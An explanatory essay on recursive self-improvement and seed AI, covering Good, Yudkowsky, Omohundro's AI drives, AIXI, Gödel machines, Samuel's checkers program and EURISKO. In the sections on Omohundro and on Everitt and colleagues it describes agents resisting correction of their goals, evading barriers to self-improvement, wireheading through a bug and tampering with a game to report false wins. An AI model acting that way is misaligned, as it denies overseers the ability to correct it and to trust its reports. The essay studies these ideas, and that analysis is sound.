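# Whether a goal-seeking system that improves itself is a seed for strong AI, and how close current systems come

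## The claim, its terms and its five premises

A seed AI is a hypothetical AI system designed to improve itself step by step until it reaches general intelligence. The idea grew out of an older argument in AI forecasting that, because designing machines takes intelligence, a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one again. If the argument is right, nobody has to build strong AI directly, because it would be enough to build a weaker system that pursues a goal and can improve its own means of pursuing it.

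*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes software that improves itself in a limited way as already quite common. The dispute is about how much follows from this. A program can improve itself without its improvements building on one another. Even if they do, they may all be confined to the task the program started with.

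### From Good's machine to the seed

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small further percentage. They could educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

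The most quoted version of the claim is I. J. Good's, from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, as long as each does what it is capable of.

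Chalmers kept this apart from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster and not necessarily smarter. Say each generation needs two years of its own working time to double the speed of its successor. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many generations fit into four years, though Chalmers granted that physics would end the series long before infinity. The four-year total also counts only thinking time, but a designer may have to wait for a chip to be manufactured or a long experiment to finish.

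Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine that already outdoes every human at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was interested in the stage before that. In a 1999 mailing-list post, he wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his default picture of the future was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which appeared as a book chapter in 2007, gives the fullest account. It defines a seed AI as one that its designers intend from the start to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

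Yudkowsky gave self-knowledge a new place in the design. Good's engineers build a brilliant machine and then teach it how it works. Yudkowsky's designers start with a complete mind made of primitive, awkward parts and use whatever intelligence it shows, however little, to help build the rest of it.

Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement, and most later definitions depend on this distinction. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but human brains have stayed roughly the same. He called this a *weakly* self-improving process, in which content helps produce better content but the improver stays constant. In a *strongly* self-improving process, better content also makes the improver more intelligent. He knew of no example of strong self-improvement in nature.

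Yudkowsky added a condition that enthusiasts often leave out, which is that a seed AI yields nothing until it has some intelligence to work with. He wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The claim that a narrow optimiser could grow into strong AI therefore goes further than both Good's 1965 argument and Yudkowsky's 2002 account. In 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* listed open-ended growth from a system without general intelligence as something a cautious safety engineer should plan for. The corresponding assumption for a cautious forecaster was that takeoff needs intelligence near the human level.

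### The terms

A system is goal-seeking if it chooses its actions by how much they advance an objective. It doesn't need feelings to do this. Good answered the worry that machines lack motives by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

Optimisation is the usual mechanism. An optimisation system proposes candidates, scores them against an objective, and keeps or builds on the better ones. The evaluator is whatever provides the score, such as a game result, a test suite, a proof checker or a person.

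Self-improvement is a lasting change that a system makes to itself and that raises its performance on its objective. An optimising compiler can find thousands of ways to make other programs run faster, but as Yudkowsky noted, these are not *self*-improvements. A chatbot that corrects a draft and then forgets the episode has not improved itself either, because the change doesn't last. Researchers use the term more loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found researchers using it for revising an answer, training on self-generated data, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that carry out AI research.

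Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which the changes also reach the process that produces later improvements. Yampolskiy's gloss is that the system "gets better at getting better". Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a compact notation:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever is changing, k counts the versions, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, meaning the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In ordinary self-improvement the improver is the same at every step, so the subscript on I is unnecessary. In recursive self-improvement the improver also changes. Liu and colleagues stress that a series of successively better agents does not establish that I has changed.

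Other writers define *recursive self-improvement* differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Yudkowsky popularised the phrase and may have coined it, and that people now use it inconsistently. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a loose definition, which requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system from then on. The AI company Anthropic is stricter. In *When AI builds itself*, it reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Yampolskiy adds the requirement that the gains grow with time. A coding agent that edits its own code can meet the loose definition without meeting either of the others.

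Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about *self-sustaining acceleration*, AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, which is a much stricter condition than Good needed.

Strong AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence, means a system with general ability at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. The philosopher John Searle used the term differently, for the thesis that a suitable program would have a mind. The boundary of general intelligence is vague. The collection *Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what it is, and offers a loose description that includes solving varied problems in varied contexts and learning to solve new ones.

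### One chess program, four degrees

A program can play chess by looking some moves ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. The score is a weighted sum of values for each piece, mobility and the safety of the king. The program could improve itself in four ways, each changing a deeper part of how it works than the last.

1. It tunes its parameters. After each game a fixed rule nudges the weights up or down. The program gets stronger, but it can never come to value a feature of the position for which the sum has no term.
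2. It learns from data that it generates. The program plays itself and trains on the games, so it no longer depends on a stock of human games, and its opponent gets stronger as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go in this way, and did so, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out, with a fixed underlying design.
3. It rewrites its own program. An editing module reads the code that chooses moves, tries out changes, and keeps those that win more test games. It might add a new term to the sum or throw out the search method altogether. The editing module itself stays as the programmers left it.
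4. It rewrites the part that does the rewriting. Now the edits extend to the editing module: how it comes up with changes, which it tries first, how many test games it demands before accepting one.

Only the program that edits its own editing module is recursive in the sense above. The chess example also shows that skill at a task need not make a system better at improving itself, since a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. For a coding agent, the task and self-improvement require much more similar skills, which is why systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, attract much more attention in this debate than game-playing programs do.

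A system can improve the part of itself that makes the improvements and still stop getting better. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs and that someone then applies to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent (the figures are only illustrative), and after a few more passes it reaches a version that it can't improve.

### The five premises

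Chalmers split the argument into premises so that opponents would have to choose which one to deny. His premises were that there will be human-level AI, that people or machines will soon extend it beyond human level, and that AI far beyond human level will soon follow. This division suits Good's version of the argument. The claim about seeds starts below human level, with a system that may be good at only one thing, so it divides into different premises.

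1. *A goal-seeking system has reason to improve itself.* Greater competence helps with almost any goal, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued. Good saw a snag in 1962: a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.
2. *People can build such systems, and the changes can reach the improver.* In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. He called it the fundamental open problem of the field whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent one more capable than itself.
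3. *Gains compound instead of fading.* J. S. Hall, in a paper on self-improving AI, pointed out a gap in the logic here. Suppose humans can build a mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another equal, but nothing follows about unlimited improvement by either. Cunningham and colleagues make the economist's version of the point against Good's "unquestionably": the explosion may not come if ideas get harder to find.
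4. *Available computing power does not stop the process.* Every candidate change costs something to test. Suppose the chess program wants to know whether an edit has really raised its win rate. By ordinary statistics, halving the size of the gain it is looking for roughly quadruples the number of games it has to play, so as the easy improvements run out the bill per improvement goes up.
5. *Gains spread from narrow skill to general ability.* Yudkowsky pictured a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and argued that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to lift the rest. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the opposite, that AI gets steadily better at the narrow work of optimising AI while its broader usefulness lags behind.

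How many of these a person has to accept depends on the conclusion.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| A useful optimiser | People can build a system that improves itself (the first half of premise 2) |
| A fast one, whose progress speeds up | The changes reach the improver, the gains compound, and computing power holds out (premises 2, 3 and 4) |
| A seed for strong AI | All of that, and the gains spread to general ability (premises 2 to 5), with premise 1 as well if nobody builds the drive to improve into the system |

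Unlike the other four premises, premise 1 isn't needed if engineers build the improvement loop in by hand, as Yudkowsky's designers do. It then makes no difference whether the system would have looked for improvements unasked. The premise matters for what a system might do that nobody intended.

The premise in the last row is also stronger than the claim requires. Steady gains would be enough if they lasted until the system reached general ability, so someone can doubt the explosion and still believe in the seed. The premise about spread can't be weakened in this way. Suppose the chess program rewrites its own rewriter, each gain makes the next one easier, and computing power is plentiful. Without the spread, it would still only become an unbeatable chess program.

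### What counts as the "self"

Good remarked in 1962 that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or many. The word "self" is now ambiguous in the same way, and a lot of disagreement about recursive self-improvement comes from people differing on what counts as part of the system.

In the narrowest sense, the "self" that improves is the model, meaning the trained network and its weights. A wider definition adds the harness, the surrounding code that controls a language model's prompts, memory, tools and search. Chen and colleagues regard changes to the harness as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent can read and edit that code directly. The widest definition covers a whole company, including its models, staff and data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defends this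 reading of Good, arguing that the idea concerns a feedback process in the development of technology, which can run through agents, humans, automated evaluators and hardware together. It also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that each round adds to the capacity for the next. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the process feeds back on itself.

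Whether a system has improved itself depends on what counts as the self. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code. If the self is the model, Claude has not improved itself, because writing the code did not change the weights of the version that wrote it. If the self also includes the harness, only code for the harness counts as self-improvement. If the self is Anthropic, self-improvement is a fair description, because the company is using its own product to build the next one, but that self includes human engineers.

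The "self" can also be read as a series of versions. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark on the prospect that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". In that case, no version changes itself. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that if most of the source code is new in each generation, it's hard to say what the "self" is, and the system may just be creating a different one that is better at the same goals. He also held that when unenhanced human scientists use improving software to write better AI, "we can't really talk about self-improvement", only about indirect self-improvement.

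Eryk Salvaggio's November 2026 essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, centres on this question. He takes from Chen and colleagues the idea that every improvement loop is a bet that some signal can stand in for human judgement. The quality of the loop therefore depends on how well an automatic signal replaces that judgement for a particular task, and good substitutes exist mainly where a machine can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. He suggests that a system sealed off with only its own signals behaves like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. Using many agents doesn't solve this, he argues, because they are copies with the same training, and amplification needs variety. In one experiment he cites as evidence, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and had human researchers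 grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but were bad at choosing hypotheses and at seeing when an approach had failed and they should start over.

This objection is serious if the "self" that improves is a model, or a thousand copies of one, working unattended. It is much weaker if the self is a company, because the staff supply the new direction and outside signals that Salvaggio finds missing. Anthropic uses both boundaries. Its speed-up is that of the whole company, including staff, but its definition of recursive self-improvement leaves the staff out. Salvaggio and Anthropic agree that no AI system now builds its successor alone, but they disagree about whether a company that gets faster with AI is on the way to a system that does.

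## Why a goal-seeking system would rewrite itself, and what a provably sound one costs

Premise 1 holds that a goal-seeking system has reason to improve itself, even if no one asked it to. The usual source is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which lists several "drives", or tendencies a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Self-improvement is near the top of the list.

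### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro considers any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

A powerful enough robot can change its own software or hardware. Even if its only goal is chess, such a change can be worth more than any single move, because a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps in every later game. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, gives better chess search algorithms as an example.

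A robot that rewrites itself keeps its bad changes as well as its good ones. If a rewrite subtly altered its goal, the robot would spend the rest of its existence pursuing what it now considers the wrong thing. It therefore has reason to model its own workings carefully before changing them. It also has reason to state its goal explicitly, because later versions will make their own changes, and a goal buried in an algorithm is easy to damage by accident.

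Omohundro expected the goal to end up as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. He relied on a theorem from economics, which says that an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where it began.

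The last step concerns the utility function itself. The system rates every possible action by its current function, including the action of replacing that function. A future version with different goals would usually do worse by the current ones, so the system has reason to improve its means and protect its ends. Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

- a utility function that refers to its own stored value
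- one so large that deleting unused parts saves worthwhile space
- a conflict in which visibly adopting a taste for retaliation deters an opponent

He also thought it hopeless to block self-improvement with barriers. A system without access to its own code could build a second agent to run the improved computation, or add a layer of software on top of itself and edit that.

### Chess engines, people and cautious machines

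Omohundro limited his claim that goal-seeking systems would rewrite themselves to "sufficiently advanced" systems. The argument needs a system that represents itself as something its actions can change and that can predict the effects of the change. An ordinary chess engine pursues a goal with superhuman skill but never edits its own code, because it doesn't meet these conditions. Its actions are legal moves and its model of the world contains only a board, so rewriting its search routine is never among the options it compares. A coding agent that can edit its own harness comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

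The system also needs enough time left to benefit from the change, so a program whose only goal is to win its current game should leave its code alone. Suppose a program wins half its games, and a rewrite would raise that to 52 per cent but take as long as playing 100 games. The program would forgo 50 wins during the rewrite and then gain two per hundred games, so it would break even after 2,500 games. With 10,000 games' worth of time ahead, it would win about 150 more games by rewriting itself, but a 3 per cent chance that the rewrite breaks it for good would wipe out that gain.

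Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined Omohundro's paper as one of five predictions. Their online version, *AI prediction case study 5*, divides the thesis into a weak claim, that AI systems of a generic design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They regard the weak claim as nearly certain, but think the strong one needs extra assumptions, and they test it against people. Some people want to improve themselves, which Omohundro took as support, but many don't, and some give up mental sharpness for other pleasures. A reader replied under the post that people learn only with great effort and have short working lives, and that these limits would hardly apply to a machine.

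Armstrong and colleagues also doubt that a system would turn itself into a strict maximiser of expected utility. Such a maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, so a system might judge the change too dangerous. A system that stays as it is might also be exploitable in theory but lose very little in practice, as people do when they buy extended warranties. These are good objections to the step about utility functions, but they do little to weaken the case for self-improvement, because a system with messy goals still benefits from better ways to pursue them.

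The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a more direct challenge in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), arguing that an improved AI threatens the unimproved original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. An AI about to rewrite itself would face its own alignment problem. Salib points out that it also couldn't count on reversing a mistake, because a successor whose goals had drifted would want to keep the new ones. He grants that some systems might be unable to see the danger, and that others might have solved the problem and could improve safely.

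Salib's objection matters more for some changes than for others. Code that produces the same outputs in half the time is unlikely to threaten anyone's goals, but retraining the whole system might. The objection also matters little where developers run the improvement loop themselves, but Salib has found a real gap in the argument that a system would improve itself unprompted. He and Omohundro both start from a system that protects its goals, but they disagree about whether it could tell a safe change from a dangerous one.

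### Which agents would change their own goals

Whether a system protects its goals depends on what it maximises. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed this for idealised agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step the agent acts, receives some input from the world and earns a utility between 0 and 1. Later utility counts for less, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The agent can also rewrite itself without penalty at any step, because part of each action selects the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that it will use from the next step on.

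Their example is a general agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent discovers that, because of a bug, a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. As a made-up illustration, let γ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Continuing to play gives 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. After running the command, the agent would have no reason to play well, and would get only 0.1 a step by its original utility function, or 1 in total. The value of the command, counted from the next step, depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

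| Agent | How it values the future | Playing on | Using the command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming it will go on choosing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current function, predicting what its changed self would choose | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, no policy beats switching to a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may change itself by accident, possibly with ruinous results. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that do equally well by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) contains a weaker version of this last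 result, in which the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem holds regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

So Omohundro's claim about goals is true of only one of the three kinds of agent, the realistic one, and even there the proof assumes that the agent knows what every self-modification would do. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist the correction, and it may also turn itself into an agent that no longer explores or learns new values.

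The theorem supports only half of Omohundro's argument because it doesn't cover self-improvement. The realistic agent starts with an optimal policy and its thinking takes no time, so it has nothing to improve. It would have a reason to improve if thinking took time, and Everitt and colleagues do mention that a rewrite is worth allowing if it saves computing time and leaves behaviour essentially unchanged. A theory of self-improvement therefore has to account for computing time, and the place to start is a brute-force method for finding programs.

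### Searching through every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published universal search, a procedure for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them together to check them is quick. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the search as running every possible program in parallel. A program *l* bits long gets a fraction 1/2ˡ of the computer's time, so shorter programs get more. The search checks each program's output and stops at the first correct answer.

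Suppose that some program of *l* bits solves the problem in time *t*, including the check. Since it gets only 1/2ˡ of the computer's time, the whole search takes at most

2ˡ × *t*

which is the bound that Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives for Levin's algorithm. The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem. If a brilliant factoring method exists that nobody has discovered, universal search already matches it up to a fixed multiple, for numbers of any size. The proof assumes a quick way to check answers and a program that finds one.

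The multiple is the trouble. Here is the bound for a program that solves its problem in one millisecond.

| Length of the program | Factor 2ˡ | Time for the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 17 minutes |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | about 36,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

The last figure is roughly three billion times the age of the universe, and 100 bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text. Each further bit doubles the time, so a computer a million times faster would extend the search by only 20 bits, or two and a half characters. No physically possible supply of computing power would make this method practical.

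Hutter's own algorithm removes the huge multiple from the program's running time and covers any well-defined problem, even where checking an answer is slow. It spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It spends another tenth computing those limits for the given input, and the rest running the program with the best limit so far. For any program with such a proof, the algorithm takes at most five times the proven limit, plus two further amounts of time. The first is the time needed to compute the limit, multiplied by a constant that doubles with every extra bit in the program or in the formula for its limit. This is manageable only if the limit is very quick to compute. The second is a fixed time for finding the proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length. By Hutter's formula, this fixed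 time exceeds 10³² steps for a proof of 100 bits, or about three million billion years at a billion steps a second.

### AIXI and its time-bounded version

Universal search solves one stated problem at a time. A strong AI would have to act in a world it doesn't know in advance, and it couldn't rely on testing behaviours one by one, because a single test could take its whole life. Hutter's answer was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which he introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and explained at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

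AIXI treats every program that could be generating its experience as a hypothesis about the world. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has seen and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit world counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. It then picks the policy with the highest weighted total of future reward:

value of a policy = Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × (reward the policy earns in world *q*)

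The sum runs over all the surviving programs *q*. The agent starts with no knowledge of chess, physics or language and has to learn all of it from experience.

Hutter proved that no other policy does at least as well as this kind of agent in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved that the agent's average reward approaches the best achievable, for classes of environments where a single policy can achieve this in all of them. He argues, but has not proved, that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. All of this assumes that the world follows some computable probability distribution, that rewards arrive from outside, and that computation is unlimited. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output.

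The time-bounded version, AIXItl, could in principle run on a computer. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward. To choose each action, it runs all the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

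Hutter proved that, measured by these justified estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as every agent within the limits that has such a proof. If one of those agents could outperform humans, AIXItl would match it. AIXItl's program is tiny because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits on size, time and proof length. A seed with practically no intelligence can therefore be enough.

That seems to contradict Yudkowsky, who held that a seed AI yields nothing until it has some intelligence to work with. The two are compatible because a seed without intelligence has to make up for it with search, which takes a very long time. Each action takes on the order of 2ˡ × *t* steps, so if the agent worth finding is 100 bits long and needs a millisecond per action, AIXItl needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ years per action. It also has to finish the proof search before its first action, and Hutter expects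 that to take far longer than the actions because the proofs are much longer than the programs.

### The Gödel machine

Neither universal search nor AIXItl improves itself. Each follows a fixed procedure, so it would be as slow on the thousandth problem as on the first. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), could change any part of its own software, including the part that decides on changes.

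The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a set of axioms written into the machine. The axioms describe:

- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the machine's state
- the machine's own initial code
- what its designers know about the environment
- the rewards, and the cost of computation
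- the utility function that the machine is to maximise
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability

There is nothing circular about a program that contains its own description, since software can include a routine that prints that software.

The proof searcher writes candidate replacement programs, and for each it looks for a proof of one particular statement, the target theorem:

utility of switching to the new program at time *t* > utility of keeping the present code and searching on

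When it finds a proof, a small routine checks that time *t* has not passed, waits for it, and hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the old one's standard. The Gödel machine therefore treats its goals much as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. It also has a reason to improve, because its utility function counts the time spent thinking.

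Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for a better one. This holds even though the machine takes the first rewrite that passes, because the right-hand side of the target theorem, the value of "searching on", already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find later. If a much better one were due to turn up soon, waiting would be worth more, so the inequality would be false and could not be proved. For the same reason, a proof covers the effect of a change on all later changes, so the machine needs no second layer of software to supervise the first.

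Schmidhuber's theorem assumes consistent axioms and a utility function that someone can write down formally. For the result to mean anything in practice, the axioms must also be true of the actual hardware and the world. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof runs its original software until it stops.

Self-improvement towards a fixed goal adds only the abilities that the goal rewards, so it need not make a system more intelligent. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in such an environment might delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher, and that would be the right decision by its own utility function.

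### The limits of proving a successor sound

A Gödel machine would answer Salib's worry because it changes itself only after proving that the change serves its present goal. It is unclear how many useful changes can be proved this way.

The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, whose first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if a program can list the axioms and they are rich enough for arithmetic. Those statements may include some that say a particular rewrite is useful, and the machine cannot make such a rewrite even with unlimited computing power. Rice's theorem adds that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of programs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited life. He also argues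 that if no proof exists that a change is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". The second reply is weak, because human engineers routinely adopt changes after testing them, without proof.

A machine that rewrites itself also can't fully prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the machine can't prove this from those same axioms. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The machine therefore can't prove in general that whatever its successor proves from the same axioms will be true. It could prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

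A provably sound system could still make modest rewrites. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the change would save more time over a long life than it takes to install, without calculating the exact utility of either option. Large redesigns are harder to justify because their value depends on what a new and unfamiliar system would later do, and a seed would need such redesigns to become strong AI.

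### Where the cost comes from

The Gödel machine doesn't escape the cost of brute force at the start. Its first proof searcher is a form of universal search, run over methods of generating proofs instead of over answers. If the method that works has probability P in the searcher's initial ranking, and needs *f* steps, the search takes on the order of

*f* / P

steps. With a ranking that knows nothing except program length, P is about 1/2ˡ and the table of search times applies unchanged. Schmidhuber puts the slowdown of the fixed searchers at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to a program of about 3,300 bits, or some 400 characters. The Gödel machine can in principle prove its way to a faster searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the slow one.

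The theory shows that a general self-improver is possible in principle, but in this form it would take too much computation to run. It also shows that a better way of proposing changes would make one practical. The length of a change affects the search time only because a search without prior knowledge has no better guide. If a generator produced a working change once in a thousand attempts, P would be 1/1,000 and the search would take about a thousand attempts, however long the change was. Schmidhuber's design allows such a generator, since its designers may choose any initial ranking and starting software.

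The other way to reduce the work is to stop requiring proofs. Yampolskiy contrasts brute-force search, which he calls infeasible in practice, with a system that has enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had tried a form of testing with a "success-story algorithm", which let a learner modify itself and then undid the changes that had not led to faster reward. Coding agents that rewrite themselves also rely on tests. Tests take far less work than proofs, but they show only how a change performed on the cases tested, so the cautious AI in Salib's argument would still have grounds to refuse a change that passed.

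## Narrow systems that improve themselves, and where they stop

Programs that improve themselves by trial rather than by proof have existed since the 1950s. They show that people can build a system that improves itself, which is the first half of premise 2. But each gained ability quickly in one area and then stopped improving, mostly for similar reasons.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wanted computers to learn from experience so that people would not have to program every detail. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum.

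The program played both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move by comparing its earlier score for a position with the score it got from looking further ahead. A gap between the two suggested that some terms had too much weight and others too little. If Alpha won, Beta took Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to get it unstuck.

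Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. When a term repeatedly proved a poor guide, the program moved it to the back of the queue of unused terms and brought in the next one. The program could not adjust one further term, the advantage in pieces, because that term defined the task. Samuel noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

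Samuel's checkers program played extremely badly in its first seven games. After 28, people described it as a better-than-average player, and Samuel reported that a program could learn to beat its own programmer in eight to ten hours of machine time. Then progress slowed. In his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that an improved version still could not beat the masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that this kind of learning had soon approached a plateau. Even players below master strength had found ways to steer the later version into positions that it played very badly.

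Samuel had identified a likely cause in 1959. He thought the program should generate its own terms, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so, and he had been unable to define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. The program could only reweigh and swap the terms he had written. It covers the first two of the four degrees, since it tuned its parameters and did so partly on games that it generated.

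### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built programs that invented their own terms. His first, AM (1976), started from elementary set theory and arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. Then it stopped finding new things. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that AM's success had been partly a fluke. AM altered short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and many basic mathematical ideas can be written briefly in Lisp, so a blind change often produced another sensible idea. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the changes mostly stopped producing anything useful.

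AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, never changed. EURISKO treated heuristics as concepts too, so they could create, test and delete one another. For years the results were terrible, because each rule was a large block of code and almost any change broke it. Lenat fixed this by splitting every rule into many small labelled parts, or slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to make sense again.

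In one run, EURISKO loosened a successful rule by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new rule counted as relevant far more often but was never more useful. EURISKO deleted it and changed its own process for making changes by writing several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in that part of a heuristic.

EURISKO is best known for winning a war game tournament, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spent a trillion-credit budget on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts and a respectable starting fleet of about twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleets, fought simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily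 armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. The program produced the innovative designs, but each morning Lenat reviewed the night's output, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. The loop therefore included a human evaluator as well as the simulated battles, and nobody knows how far it would have got without him.

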